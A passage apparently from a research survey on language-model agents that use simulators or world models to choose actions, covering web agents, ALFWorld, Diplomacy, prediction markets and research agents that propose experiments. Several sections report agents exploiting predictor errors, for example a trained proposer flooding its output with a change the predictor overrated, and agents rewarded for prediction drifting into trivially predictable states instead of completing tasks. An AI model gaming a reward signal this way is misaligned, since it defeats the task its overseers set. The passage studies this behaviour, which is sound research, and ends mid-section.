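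Comparing the two untrained models gives early, tentative evidence about scale. Moving from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised success by 3.8 points on VisualWebArena, made no difference on Online-Mind2Web and led to one fewer completed task on Mind2Web-Live, where both models did slightly worse than the agent with no simulator. On live sites, training on examples of what clicks do helped more than a tenfold increase in parameters. Adding more examples mostly helped too, with diminishing returns on Mind2Web-Live. A further 25,000 examples from each VisualWebArena site raised success there from 21.9% to 23.2%, or by three tasks.

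These figures measure how often the agent succeeds, not how often it exploits the simulator's errors, so they don't show whether the errors that remain in a better simulator are the ones that make an action score highest. Gu and colleagues also left scrolling out of the training data because it had contributed little to performance. The agent can still scroll, so it can take an action that Dreamer-7B was not trained to simulate.

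### A wrong prediction about scrolling

GPT-4o can also wrongly predict what scrolling will show, as in one failure from the paper's appendix. The user wants a white printer of the same brand as a product in a picture, with at least 11 reviews and an average rating above 4. The agent has search results for HP printers on the screen and considers clicking "Next Page", scrolling down, or stopping with an answer. GPT-4o predicts that scrolling will reveal a new set of printers, but it only reveals the bottom of the page, with links to the privacy policy and a box for email updates.

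The three candidates score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Scrolling presumably had the 0.5, since Gu and colleagues attribute the failure to the wrong prediction. When they correct the description, scrolling scores 0.2. If so, the false description raised its score by 0.3 and led the agent to choose it over the candidate rated 0.4.

The prediction was plausible because many sites load more results as the user scrolls, so a scorer that checks for unreasonable pages has no basis for rejecting it. Averaging over more rollouts wouldn't help either if they all rely on the same assumption.

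The other descriptions are also odd. The one for "Next Page" implies that items 13 to 24 are on the screen, while the one for scrolling suggests that the list ends at item 12. WebDreamer simulates each candidate action separately, so its predictions can disagree even about which page the agent is on. GPT-4o also predicts that stopping will remove an HP printer with 12 reviews from the list, although stopping only submits an answer. If that printer met the user's conditions, stopping was the best action and the simulator underrated it.

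A wrong prediction does little harm if it leads to a needless scroll, since the agent sees the real page and chooses again, but it could do much more harm if it leads the agent to click a button that places an order. Simulation protects the user from irreversible actions only if the simulator correctly predicts what those actions will do.

### Predicted and obtained value

Gu and colleagues report how often WebDreamer succeeds, but not how the scores of its chosen actions compare with what those actions achieved. The only test they report with more candidates is one that removes the filter. Their results therefore don't show how fast overestimation grows with the number of candidates, or at what point adding more would do harm. Researchers could measure this by having the same scorer rate the real next page after each click, then repeating the experiment with more candidates.

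The paper includes a ranking test on 141 decision points, each with a correct action and, on average, two plausible wrong ones. The correct action scored at least as high as every alternative in 83% of cases with Dreamer-7B as the simulator, and in 81% with GPT-4o. Because ties count as correct, a simulator that made every action look equally promising would get 100% despite being useless for choosing between them. Rollouts with longer horizons failed in much the same way.

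### Two related agents

*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar agent built at about the same time. The researchers first showed four commercial language models a page and an action, and asked them to pick the real next page from two options. The models were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, so the researchers trained their own simulator.

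To produce the training data, GPT-4o-mini attempted 870 invented tasks on the simulated websites of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks. A program compared the pages before and after each action and listed the elements that had appeared, disappeared or changed. A language model turned each list into a short description, and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict the description. The scorer was a second copy of Llama, trained to estimate how far along a task is.

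With GPT-4o as proposer, this raised success on WebArena from 12.8% to 16.6%. In a test on 200 tasks with GPT-4o-mini as proposer, the full agent reached 22.0%, compared with 18.0% when the scorer received no predictions. Using an untrained GPT-4o-mini as simulator didn't help, giving 17.5%. A simulator trained to write out the whole next page did worst, at 14.5%, probably because most of a page stays the same after a click, which obscures the important change.

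Chae and colleagues classified 50 wrong predictions. Of these, 42% included something made up, such as a product the shop didn't sell. A made-up product can raise the score of a bad click, so these errors are more likely to mislead the agent than vague descriptions, which made up another 24%. Success tended to rise as the agent considered more candidates, but overestimation could also have grown, and they didn't measure it.

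Both agents have to execute one of their candidates even if all of them score badly. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, February 2026) introduced WAC, which can reject the whole list. A judge rates each predicted outcome 0, 0.5 or 1 and gives its reasons. If no candidate reaches a set threshold, the proposer receives the low-rated actions with the reasons and suggests new actions. This repeats up to a fixed number of rounds. The simulator can also advise the proposer before it makes its first suggestions.

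Further rounds of proposals give a good action missing from the first list another chance to appear, but they also add candidates whose outcomes the simulator might overrate. The feedback steers proposals towards whatever the judge rates highly, whether or not it works on the real page. Because of the threshold, a simulator that is too optimistic about every action can also lead the agent to accept a candidate it should have replaced.

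Shen and colleagues tested WAC against their own versions of the reactive agent and WebDreamer. With Qwen3-VL-Plus, WAC solved 24.5% of the VisualWebArena tasks, and the other two each solved 22.7%. On all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks, the reactive agent solved 12.7%, WebDreamer 14.7% and WAC 16.0%. The differences were much larger with GLM-4.5V on the 56 classifieds tasks, where the reactive agent solved 12, WebDreamer 19 and WAC 21. The benefit of WebDreamer's method therefore varies a lot with the model used. The evidence for WAC's additions is weaker, because with Qwen on those 56 tasks, the feedback loop added one solved task to WebDreamer's total and the advice added another.

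### Simulation-based web agents in late 2026

The best web agents have since scored far higher, mostly with other methods. *OpAgent* (2026) reached 71.6% on WebArena, the highest result on the benchmark's leaderboard in January 2026. It combines reinforcement learning on live websites with separate modules that help it recover from errors.

Simulation can still improve an older model. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (September 2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 13.9% of the tasks in WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, when it acted reactively. Choosing the best of five candidates without simulation raised this to 21.8%, and adding a trained simulator raised it to 28.5%. Ranking alone helped much more than in WebDreamer's shopping test, and simulation added a similar gain.

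That simulator was trained on a different objective. A judge model received the simulator's description of an action's result and two real pages, one produced by that action and one by another. The simulator earned a reward if the judge matched the description to the right page. A planner needs descriptions that distinguish one candidate action from another, and this objective rewards them. On new examples, the judge chose the right page 80.8% of the time with this simulator's descriptions and 74.5% of the time with Dreamer-7B's.

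With descriptions from GPT-4o, it succeeded only 49.4% of the time, no better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's success as WebDreamer's simulator. The matching test represented pages as text while WebDreamer used screenshots, which may account for some of the difference. If not, GPT-4o's predictions must have helped WebDreamer for some reason other than accuracy. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a November study of agents that operate desktop software, adds to the doubt. It found that once an agent had a tutorial for its task, even real screenshots of what would follow each action added almost nothing.

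## Does the imagined outcome improve a language agent's choice?

Unlike the desktop agents that had a tutorial, a model with less guidance can choose much better when it sees the real outcomes in advance. Chae and colleagues gave four commercial models a web page, a task and ten possible actions, one of which a person had taken while completing the task. The models picked that action 49% of the time on average. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53% to 73% when the prompt also included the real next page for each action.

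Poor predictions can be worse than none. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a preliminary test in which perfect predictions made an agent agree more often with a teacher's actions, and noisy ones made it agree less often. They also tested an earlier method, Imagine-then-Plan, on ALFWorld, a collection of text-based household tasks. With one agent design, the method cut the share of tasks that GPT-5.4-mini solved within five attempts from 50% to 31%.

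WebDreamer's ranking test did not show whether simulation helps because of the predicted state or only because of the extra text about each candidate action. That text could help even if the prediction is wrong, for instance by stating the action's purpose.

### Changing only the note

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* separates the two effects with the equivalent of a placebo. It keeps the planner fixed and varies only the note that the scorer reads beside each candidate action. The test used 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld, each with four candidates: an action recommended by a classical planner with full information about the game, two other possible actions, and one that would fail, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent has left. A choice counted as correct if it left the fewest steps to the goal. Choosing at random would be correct about 26% of the time.

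Three open models each wrote their own notes and rated the candidates from 1 to 9. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Note beside each candidate | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Neutral filler of the same length as the prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Purpose of the action, with no prediction | 69.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
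| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Own predictions, shuffled among the candidates | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Real outcome with success and failure reversed | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| Real outcome with newly visible objects hidden | 74.8 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| Real outcome | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

The models' own predictions barely changed accuracy, even though the scorer clearly used the notes. Accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points with real outcomes and fell by 7 to 10 points with reversed ones.

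The benefit of imagined outcomes depended largely on whether the simulator correctly predicted which actions would fail. Llama predicted success for 86% of these actions, compared with 25% for Qwen and 27% for Gemma. But Qwen and Gemma correctly predicted failure mostly in decisions where their scorer had already ranked the impossible action last, so those predictions could change little.

All three models were poor at predicting which objects would come into view. In 572 of the decisions, the best action was to look somewhere new. Real outcomes raised accuracy on these decisions by 18 to 21 points, while the models' own predictions changed it by -3 to +2 points. A model's guess about what is in an unopened drawer draws on the same information as its rating of the action "open the drawer".

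The paper calls this restatement, meaning that the simulation repeats beliefs the same model could already use when it rated the action alone. If so, predictions from a better-informed model should help. Qwen's predictions did raise Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points, though they didn't help Gemma. Llama's predictions lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.3 points and Gemma's by 2.5.

### Restatement over a whole game

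Self-simulation looked much more useful when agents played full games. At each step, the agent sampled eight proposals and scored up to four distinct ones. On 134 new games, Qwen's success rate rose from 81.3% without notes to 90.3% with its own predictions. With real outcomes, it was 88.8%, only two games fewer than with predictions.

Qwen's predictions were still mostly wrong. When it followed a prediction that an unvisited place held the object it needed, the object was there 32% of the time. First visits without notes succeeded only 16% of the time, so the predictions were informative.

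The paper's explanation is that restating information becomes useful as the history grows. Without a note, the scorer has to search the history for what "go to shelf 3" would achieve. A prediction puts the relevant memory or guess next to the action. In one game, Qwen had to find a watch. Without notes, it searched the same twelve shelves twice and failed, but with predictions, it tried other furniture and found the watch in a drawer.

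Notes without predictions recovered much of the gain. Repeating what the agent had last seen at each destination brought success to 87.3%, and stating the purpose of each action brought it to 86.6%. Shuffling the predictions among the candidates cut success to 76.1%, so each note had to describe the right action. The repeated observations may have had an extra advantage, because the scorer's prompt contained at most the last ten steps and a note about an earlier visit could have restored missing information.

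The evidence from Gemma is weaker. When Gemma compared possible actions, adding its own predictions of their outcomes raised success from 70.9% to 76.9%, but it reached 77.6% when it executed its first choice without comparing. Simulation therefore only offset the loss from comparing actions without predicted outcomes. All these results come from one text environment with a one-step horizon, and the full games used a single sampling seed.

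### When the agent decides whether to simulate

WebDreamer simulates every candidate that passes its filter. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, instead let the agent decide on each turn whether to execute actions or first try them in a simulator. They tested nine models, all able to process images, on four tasks: crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice, navigating a 3D interior, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The simulator was a copy of the real environment, so bad predictions can't explain the agents' failures on these tasks. For a separate set of questions about images, the simulator was the video generator Wan2.1.

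Some agents used the simulator far more often than others. In the four tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B called it at least once in 7% of episodes, while Llama-4-Maverick did so in 99.6%. On the image questions, every model outside the Llama family used it less than 10% of the time, and GPT-5 never used it.

Access to the simulator lowered average success on the four tasks for six of the nine models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. GPT-5 gained 1 point and GPT-5-mini gained 2. Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused about 15% of the predicted outcomes. Some agents misread what the simulator showed, while others repeated actions in a loop or kept replanning without making progress. Episodes with more simulator calls also failed more often, but agents may call the simulator more in hard episodes.

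When the instructions required agents to simulate before acting, average success fell for all nine models. GPT-4o dropped from 40% to 30%, GPT-5 from 47% to 38%, and GPT-4o-mini from 27% to 4%. But this test probably exaggerates the harm, because in the published algorithm each simulated step uses one of the episode's 15 turns. GPT-4o-mini made about 12 simulator calls per episode, which left few turns for real actions. On the frozen lake task, which usually takes few moves, GPT-5's success rose from 77% to 91% when it had to simulate.

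Qian and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more reluctant to simulate. Their data support this within the two GPT pairs. GPT-4o used the simulator in 18% of episodes and GPT-4o-mini in 27%, while GPT-5 used it in 21% and GPT-5-mini in 61%. In the Llama pair, the more capable model used it more, and among the Qwen models, the middle size used it most. Reluctance isn't necessarily a mistake, since a model that can already predict an action's result has less reason to use a turn checking it.

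These results are compatible with the benefit of real outcomes in the ALFWorld decisions. In ALFWorld, the planner supplied an outcome for every candidate without using any turns, and the scorer only had to rate each one. Qian and colleagues' agents had to decide what to simulate, remember which results were imaginary, and know when to stop.

### What this means for exploitation

An agent can exploit a simulator's errors only to the extent that predictions affect its choice. Suppose the scorer's final value for candidate $i$ is

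$$\hat v_i = (1-w)\,u_i + w\,p_i,$$

where $u_i$ is its rating of the bare action, $p_i$ is the value it would give the predicted outcome alone, and $w$ is the weight it puts on the prediction. The simulator's errors then affect the final value in proportion to $w$. With $w$ near zero, they can't mislead the agent much, but correct predictions can't help it much either. An agent that never calls its simulator is the extreme case.

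In the ALFWorld decisions, self-simulation had little average effect for a different reason: the predictions $p_i$ mostly agreed with the agent's own ratings $u_i$. The scorer still put real weight on the notes, so a wrong prediction that disagrees with the agent's rating can lead it to a worse choice. When the outcomes were reversed, the share of decisions in which Qwen chose an impossible action rose from 3.7% to 12.4%.

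An average effect near zero can also hide exploitation in individual decisions. In one decision, Llama's agent was at a garbage can where it had just seen the CD it needed. Without notes, it rated taking the CD at 7.34 and going to the garbage can, where it already was, at 6.82. Llama then predicted that going to the garbage can would reveal the CD, which raised that move's score to 7.47, above the correct action of taking the CD. When the agent was given the real outcome, in which nothing happens, the move scored 5.04.

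Llama's predictions raised accuracy by 10.7 points in decisions where they were right about which of the four actions would work. They lowered it in the other decisions, and the two effects nearly cancelled. An agent can thus regularly exploit a simulator's errors without lowering its overall success rate, provided the simulator helps often enough in other decisions. Removing the simulator doesn't remove the problem, because an agent that predicts reward directly, without first predicting an outcome, can still exploit errors in that prediction.

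### Do trained or grounded simulators do better?

A simulator trained on real transitions, or given records of them, can supply information that the scorer lacks, as Chae and colleagues' results suggest. Their untrained and trained simulators both gave the scorer text about each candidate, but only the trained one raised the success rate above what the agent achieved without predictions. Extra text alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, although the trained simulator led to success on only nine more tasks out of 200 than the untrained one.

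*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* includes a similar comparison on an action-ranking benchmark, with the same tasks and candidate actions throughout. Adding descriptions from its simulator improved ranking compared with showing the actions alone. These descriptions also worked better than those from simulators trained in the usual way, to reproduce the next page or a summary of it. Both kinds of simulator produce text, so the text's content or presentation must have mattered. Shuffling the descriptions among the candidates would test this more directly.

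Zhang and colleagues' system, WorldEvolver, grounds a simulator in past experience without training it. It stores what happened after earlier actions and retrieves the most similar cases for each new prediction. It also turns past mistakes into written rules and can withhold low-confidence predictions. The agent drafts one action, reads the predicted result if there is one, and then decides how to act.

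With Gemma-4-26B as the simulator, the share of exactly correct predictions rose from 3.6% to 52.9% on ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 51.6% on ScienceWorld, a text environment with science tasks. Task success improved much less. For a standard agent using the same model, success within five attempts rose from 23.9% to 26.1% on ALFWorld and from 44.4% to 52.2% on ScienceWorld. With GPT-5.4-mini, success rose in two of four settings and fell in the other two.

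Regularly clearing the memory reduced the share of exact predictions on ScienceWorld to 20.7%, but average task success fell by only about one point. The prediction and task-success tests aren't fully comparable, because the agent kept its memory across the five attempts at each task. Still, many prediction errors evidently don't change the agent's action, or the agent can recover from them after seeing the real result.

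Training an agent to predict can also improve its actions for reasons unrelated to the predictions. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B to predict what would follow an action. They rewarded one version for matching the true next observation, another for matching a real observation from a different transition, and a third according to a coin flip. They then tested the models as ordinary agents on ALFWorld, listing possible actions in the prompt.

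| Training | Correct predictions (%) | Tasks solved in one attempt (%) | Tasks solved within 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 |
| Coin flips | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 |

Training on true observations helped most on a single attempt, but training on false ones produced most of the same gain. All three trained agents got stuck in loops far less often, which may explain part of the improvement. When the prompt didn't list the possible actions, the agent trained on true observations solved fewer tasks than the other two.

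Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found a similar result after adding a prediction exercise to the training of Qwen3-4B. Averaged over three runs, success on ALFWorld was about 47% without the exercise, 61% with true targets, 62% with shuffled targets and 71% with random words. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with true targets at full weight, success fell to zero in two of three runs and reached 85% in the third. One run with shuffled targets reached 79%.

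Wang also tried rewarding the agent for improving its predictions. With the usual scaling of rewards within a group of attempts, agents trained on ALFWorld ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing no tasks. They had settled into situations where the next observation was easy to predict.

Both studies trained the acting model itself, so the training could change its general behavior as well as teach it about the environment. That explanation doesn't apply to Chae and colleagues' agent, whose simulator was a separate model. Training the simulator left the proposer unchanged, so it could affect the agent's choices only through the text the simulator gave the scorer.

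## Diplomacy: plans that succeed in the language model and fail in the game

A shopping site changes mostly in response to the agent's clicks, and an ALFWorld kitchen stays as it is until the agent moves something. In a market or a strategy game, other people act at the same time, and the result of the agent's action depends on what they do. In their October study, *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can simulate such worlds, using records of human Diplomacy games and of trades on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events.

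In Diplomacy, seven powers command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centers. A power that holds 18 wins. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. The side with more supporting units wins a contested province, and equal forces block each other. The game uses no dice.

Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, collected the game records and built a rules engine, a program that computes the next board from all the players' orders. Diplomacy involves no chance, so the engine gives the exact result of any set of orders, including ones that nobody gave in the recorded game. Researchers can therefore take a plan that worked inside a language model and test it in the engine from the same starting position.

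### Predicting the next board

Ni and colleagues gave each model a board position and asked it to predict the next one. In one version, the model saw every player's orders, so it only had to apply the rules. In the other, it saw only the agent's own orders, as a real player would, and also had to anticipate everyone else's. A prediction counted as correct only if every unit and supply center matched.

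The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 20,000 recorded transitions from one board to the next. It predicted 65.1% of boards correctly when given every player's orders and 20.8% when given only the agent's. They also prompted OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, without fine-tuning and at low reasoning effort, and its accuracy fell from 40.5% to 7.5%.

Most of the remaining successes came from the easy phases, when players retreat beaten units or add and remove units, and their orders seldom interfere. In movement phases, when units attack and block one another, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 30.8% to 1.8% and GPT-6-Sol's from 10.1% to 1.4%.

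Some of this loss is unavoidable, since human players can choose different orders from the same board. DipNet, a neural network that Paquette and colleagues trained to imitate human players, predicted 45.9% of the other players' individual orders, more than any of the language models did. But when the engine resolved DipNet's predictions, the whole board was correct after only 0.1% of movement phases. Exact accuracy is a strict measure, since one wrong order can make the whole board wrong. A planner could do well with imperfect boards if it could still use them to identify good orders.

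### Ten phases inside the model

To test whole plans, Ni and colleagues had DipNet play one power for ten phases from each of 500 starting boards. The agent succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centers as it started with. DipNet also controlled the opponents, always choosing its most likely orders.

Each game had three versions. In the first, DipNet played in the engine, saw the true board at every phase, and succeeded 65.0% of the time. In the second, it played with the language model as the simulator, choosing orders based on the boards the model predicted. In the third, the engine replayed DipNet's orders from the simulated game, while the opponents chose new orders based on the true board. The table gives success rates in percent.

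| Simulator | All orders known: in the model | All orders known: replayed | Own orders only: in the model | Own orders only: replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 55.8 | 50.8 | 82.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 55.6 | 50.6 | 82.8 | 42.2 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 18.2 | 34.2 | 61.0 | 38.0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 41.0 | 41.4 | 83.6 | 39.8 |

When Qwen3-8B was given only the agent's orders, plans succeeded about twice as often inside the model as in the engine. The same policy succeeded in 65.0% of real games, so about 18 points of the gap arose because the imagined games were too easy. The other 23 points were lost by following orders written for boards that never occurred. Even with a better simulator, one that was given all orders, blind replay lowered success from 65.0% to 50.6%. An agent that replanned on the real board would avoid much of that loss.

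In this test, DipNet played as it always does, and the simulator overestimated its results. This overestimation isn't exploitation, because DipNet never compared plans or searched for one that the simulator rated highly.

### Choosing among candidates

In a second test, the agent did use the simulator to choose its orders. At each movement phase, DipNet proposed up to ten sets of orders, and the simulator predicted the board after each one. Each predicted board's score was the number of centers the agent would hold, plus a small bonus for surviving units. The agent executed the highest-scoring set in the game engine, then repeated the process from the actual board that resulted.

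With all orders known, the agent gained more centers as the list of candidate orders grew. With ten candidates, a Qwen3-1.7B simulator trained on 320,000 transitions did nearly as well as the game engine scoring the same lists. Given only the agent's orders, the same simulator barely improved on DipNet's first choice. When Ni and colleagues extended this version to 32 candidates, the simulator's predicted gain for the chosen orders kept rising, but the agent's actual gain did not.

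This is the optimizer's curse, and the extra search gained almost nothing. The engine found better orders in the lists, but it knew the opponents' secret orders, which no player does, so its result is an upper bound. Both versions used the same scoring formula, so the formula can't explain the difference between them. Long rollouts and a failure to replan can't explain it either, because the agent looked one phase ahead and saw the true board each time.

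Trained simulators have done better in tasks where the agent is the only actor. *From Word to World* (2026) reports that using one to verify actions improved GPT-4o's result on the shopping benchmark WebShop by 5.5%.

### Why the imagined opponents are too easy

Suppose an army can move into an empty province with a supply center, and three rivals could each send a unit there. If each rival does so 30% of the time, independently, all three stay away only 34% of the time, so the move fails about two times in three. All three staying away is still the most likely single combination of orders, so a simulator that returns only the most likely board will show the army in the province and give its owner the center.

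Ni and colleagues' simulators worked much like this, producing one board per candidate by choosing the most likely next piece of text at every step. The planner then favors orders that work only if no other player interferes. Plans succeeded more often in the imagined games than in the real ones, which fits this explanation, but the evidence is indirect because a simulator could also overestimate success in other ways.

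The simulators didn't just leave the opponents' units in place, either. In another test, Ni and colleagues changed the agent's orders and kept everyone else's fixed. When the change made no difference to the true next board, Qwen3-8B still predicted a different board 59.6% of the time if it was given only the agent's orders, and 29.4% of the time if it was also given the other players' orders.

Such differences matter a lot to a planner. Since players reveal their orders simultaneously, the opponents' orders on a given turn can't depend on which candidate the agent picks. A simulator that predicts different opposing moves for each candidate makes some candidates face weaker opposition than others, and the planner picks those. If it predicted the same wrong moves for every candidate, the candidates would share more of the error, and it would distort the choice less.

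Ni and colleagues recommend that planners consider a range of possible opposing orders, with probabilities, instead of a single guess. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes an earlier planner that used a similar approach. In its example, the search considers eight sets of orders for each power, gives each set a probability and computes its average predicted utility. This approach still needs plausible opposing orders, and the language models were poor at supplying them. Qwen3-8B predicted 30.7% of the other players' individual orders correctly and GPT-6-Sol predicted 20.7%, compared with 22.6% for always guessing each unit's most frequent order.

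### More data, longer histories, larger models

The table shows how the accuracy of the fine-tuned Qwen3 models changed with size and training data. Figures are percentages of boards predicted exactly.

| Parameters | Training transitions | All orders known | Own orders only | Own orders only, movement phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 5,000 | 48.9 | 16.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 20,000 | 59.7 | 20.1 | 1.6 |
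| 1.7 billion | 80,000 | 74.7 | 23.0 | 1.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 320,000 | 88.4 | 25.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 billion | 20,000 | 57.6 | 20.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 billion | 20,000 | 66.2 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| 8 billion | 20,000 | 65.1 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 billion | 320,000 | 93.8 | 24.4 | 1.9 |

With more data, the models learned the rules. Their predictions improved much less when they weren't given the other players' orders, and that improvement came mainly from retreats and adjustments. Without those orders, a model with 13 times as many parameters predicted no better, even though Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) found in *Democratizing Diplomacy* that larger language models play the game better.

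Adding up to ten previous phases raised accuracy only slightly, from 19.9% to at most 22.2% for a fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and from 7.5% to at most 11.9% for GPT-6-Sol. Neither model reached 2% in movement phases. When Ni and colleagues asked the models to write out the other players' orders before predicting the board, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 22.9%. In games where players negotiate, a fine-tuned model's accuracy stayed at about 18% when it was given the agent's messages.

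The results for plans are similar. With only the agent's orders, the two Qwen models overestimated success by 42 and 41 points. GPT-6-Sol, the better of the two GPT-6 models at predicting boards, overestimated it by 44 points, compared with 23 for GPT-6-Luna. Luna's smaller overestimate probably comes from impossible boards rather than better judgment about opponents. A simulated game counted as a failure if the model produced an impossible board, and Luna often produced one when all orders were known. A program can detect an impossible board, but a legal board passes the same check even if the simulated opponents are too accommodating. One pair of models is thin evidence, but here the stronger simulator overestimated success more, and its errors were probably harder to detect.

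### Imagined games as training material

The simulator was useless for choosing among candidates but fairly good at producing practice games. Ni and colleagues had DipNet play inside the Qwen3-1.7B simulator trained on 320,000 transitions, which received only the agent's orders. They kept the successful games, trained a new Qwen3-1.7B policy to copy the agent's orders in them, and tested the policy in the engine from 200 starting boards.

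| Training of the policy | Success (%) | Average change in supply centers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real games | 47.5 | -0.58 |
| 1,000 imagined games | 43.0 | -0.62 |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined games | 53.5 | -0.29 |
| 2,000 real games | 54.0 | -0.23 |
| 2,000 imagined games | 47.5 | -0.48 |
| 1,000 real games, starting from the simulator | 59.5 | -0.04 |

Adding 1,000 imagined games to 1,000 real ones helped almost as much as adding 1,000 more real games. The difference was 0.06 centers, well within its standard error of 0.11. A policy trained on 2,000 imagined games alone did worse, finishing 0.25 centers behind the one trained on 2,000 real games.

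The simulator still overestimated success, rating 72.5% of its games as successes when the engine rated 62.9% of comparable games that way. This did less damage here, probably because DipNet chose the orders, which were reasonable for the boards it was given even if those boards would never have arisen in a real game. The simulator supplied the positions and filtered the games too leniently, but nobody searched for the orders it overrated most.

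The last row of the table shows a use that involves no imagined games. Ni and colleagues trained the simulator further, as a policy, on 1,000 real games. Its success rate came close to the 61.0% of DipNet, whose orders it was copying. Starting from a simulator trained on only 20,000 transitions gave a lower rate, 55.0%. These comparisons don't separate what the model learned about consequences from its greater familiarity with boards and notation. Che and colleagues' household agents improved even when they trained on false outcomes, so familiarity may explain part of the gain.

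### The prediction market

For Polymarket, the models predicted whether a price would be higher, lower or unchanged an hour later. Qwen3-8B was right 65.5% of the time when given every trader's orders and 60.2% when given only the agent's. The figures for GPT-6-Sol were 54.6% and 48.5%. These drops are smaller than in Diplomacy, perhaps because recent prices and trades already reveal much of what the other traders are doing. With only the agent's orders, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 56.6% to 64.9% as its training set grew from 5,000 to 320,000 examples. Extra data barely helped in Diplomacy's movement phases, but here it helped even in the hours that Ni and colleagues classed as high in interaction between traders, when accuracy rose from 53.2% to 58.9%.

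Ni and colleagues ran no planning tests on the market because no engine can compute what it would have done after different orders. They did check how predictions changed when they turned the agent's purchases into sales and vice versa. From records of past trades, they estimated which way the price should then move on average. GPT-6-Sol's forecast moved that way in 84% of cases. Qwen3-8B's did so in only 52%, and many of its forecasts barely moved. Although Qwen3-8B forecast prices better, it was much worse at predicting the effect of the agent's own trades, which is what a planner would use it for.

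## Choosing machine-learning experiments by their predicted results

A language model can suggest dozens of changes to a training recipe within minutes, but testing one change may mean training a new model from scratch. A research agent can therefore use a simulator to predict the result of each candidate experiment, then run only those that look most promising. Running an experiment also shows whether the prediction was right.

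*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models predict the results of machine-learning experiments. It used records of 2,653 real experiments, which had taken an average of 65 hours each on an H100 graphics processor. A language model, usually Claude Opus 5, read a description of a reference setup and a proposed change, then estimated how much the change would improve the benchmark score. In one test, the model picked three experiments out of sixteen. When its prompt included past results from the same research environment, the gain lost by missing the best experiment fell by an average of 58%.

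Past results mattered more than the choice of predictor. In one environment, Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models by the rank correlation between predicted and real gains, which is 1 when the predicted order is fully correct. The worst model with past results reached 0.64, slightly above the 0.62 of the best model without them. Making Claude reason longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding past results at the lowest reasoning setting raised it to 0.89.

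### Running the top-rated proposals

Wang and colleagues' predictor ranked a given list of experiments. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, used a similar predictor to train the model that writes the list. Their method, LM2LM, relies on reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for every proposal the model tries. They estimate that measuring the real gain of 25,600 proposals would cost over $16 million, so LM2LM mostly uses predicted gains:

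1. The researchers run 100 experiments and record each task, change and measured gain.
2. A frozen model, GPT-6-sol, reads these records and predicts the gain of each new proposal. Its weights never change.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, more likely to suggest changes with high predicted gains.
4. After training steps 16, 40 and 64, a coding agent runs 31 to 38 of the proposals with the highest predicted gains, spread across tasks. The measured gains join the records, and training continues.

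Running the top-rated proposals targets the most harmful errors, because training makes an overrated proposal more common if it ranks at the top but not if its score is still low. In terms of the earlier regret bound, the real runs measure the error on the chosen candidate, including any systematic part, but they can still miss a good proposal that the predictor underrates.

For example, one change to the training of NanoChat, a small open language model, altered how much text the model processes between weight updates. The initial records contained no example of this change, and the predictor estimated its reward at 0.7 to 1.25, when the real reward was about -1.46. When Lin and colleagues trained a proposer without adding new results, it exploited the predictor's error, and the share of NanoChat proposals containing the change grew from about 30% to 79% by step 64. In LM2LM, the first batch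 of real runs included seven such proposals, five of which made the model worse. The predicted reward then dropped to -1.66, and the share fell to 8%.

The predictor's overall accuracy also fell without new results. It ranked pairs of proposals for the same task correctly 72% of the time at step 16 but only 37% at step 128, which is worse than guessing. With results from four rounds of real runs, its accuracy at step 128 was 61%. The two proposers were making different proposals by then, so Lin and colleagues also had the predictor rank the same proposals using each set of records. Accuracy was 44% with the original records and 61% with the updated ones.

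### How much LM2LM improved the proposals

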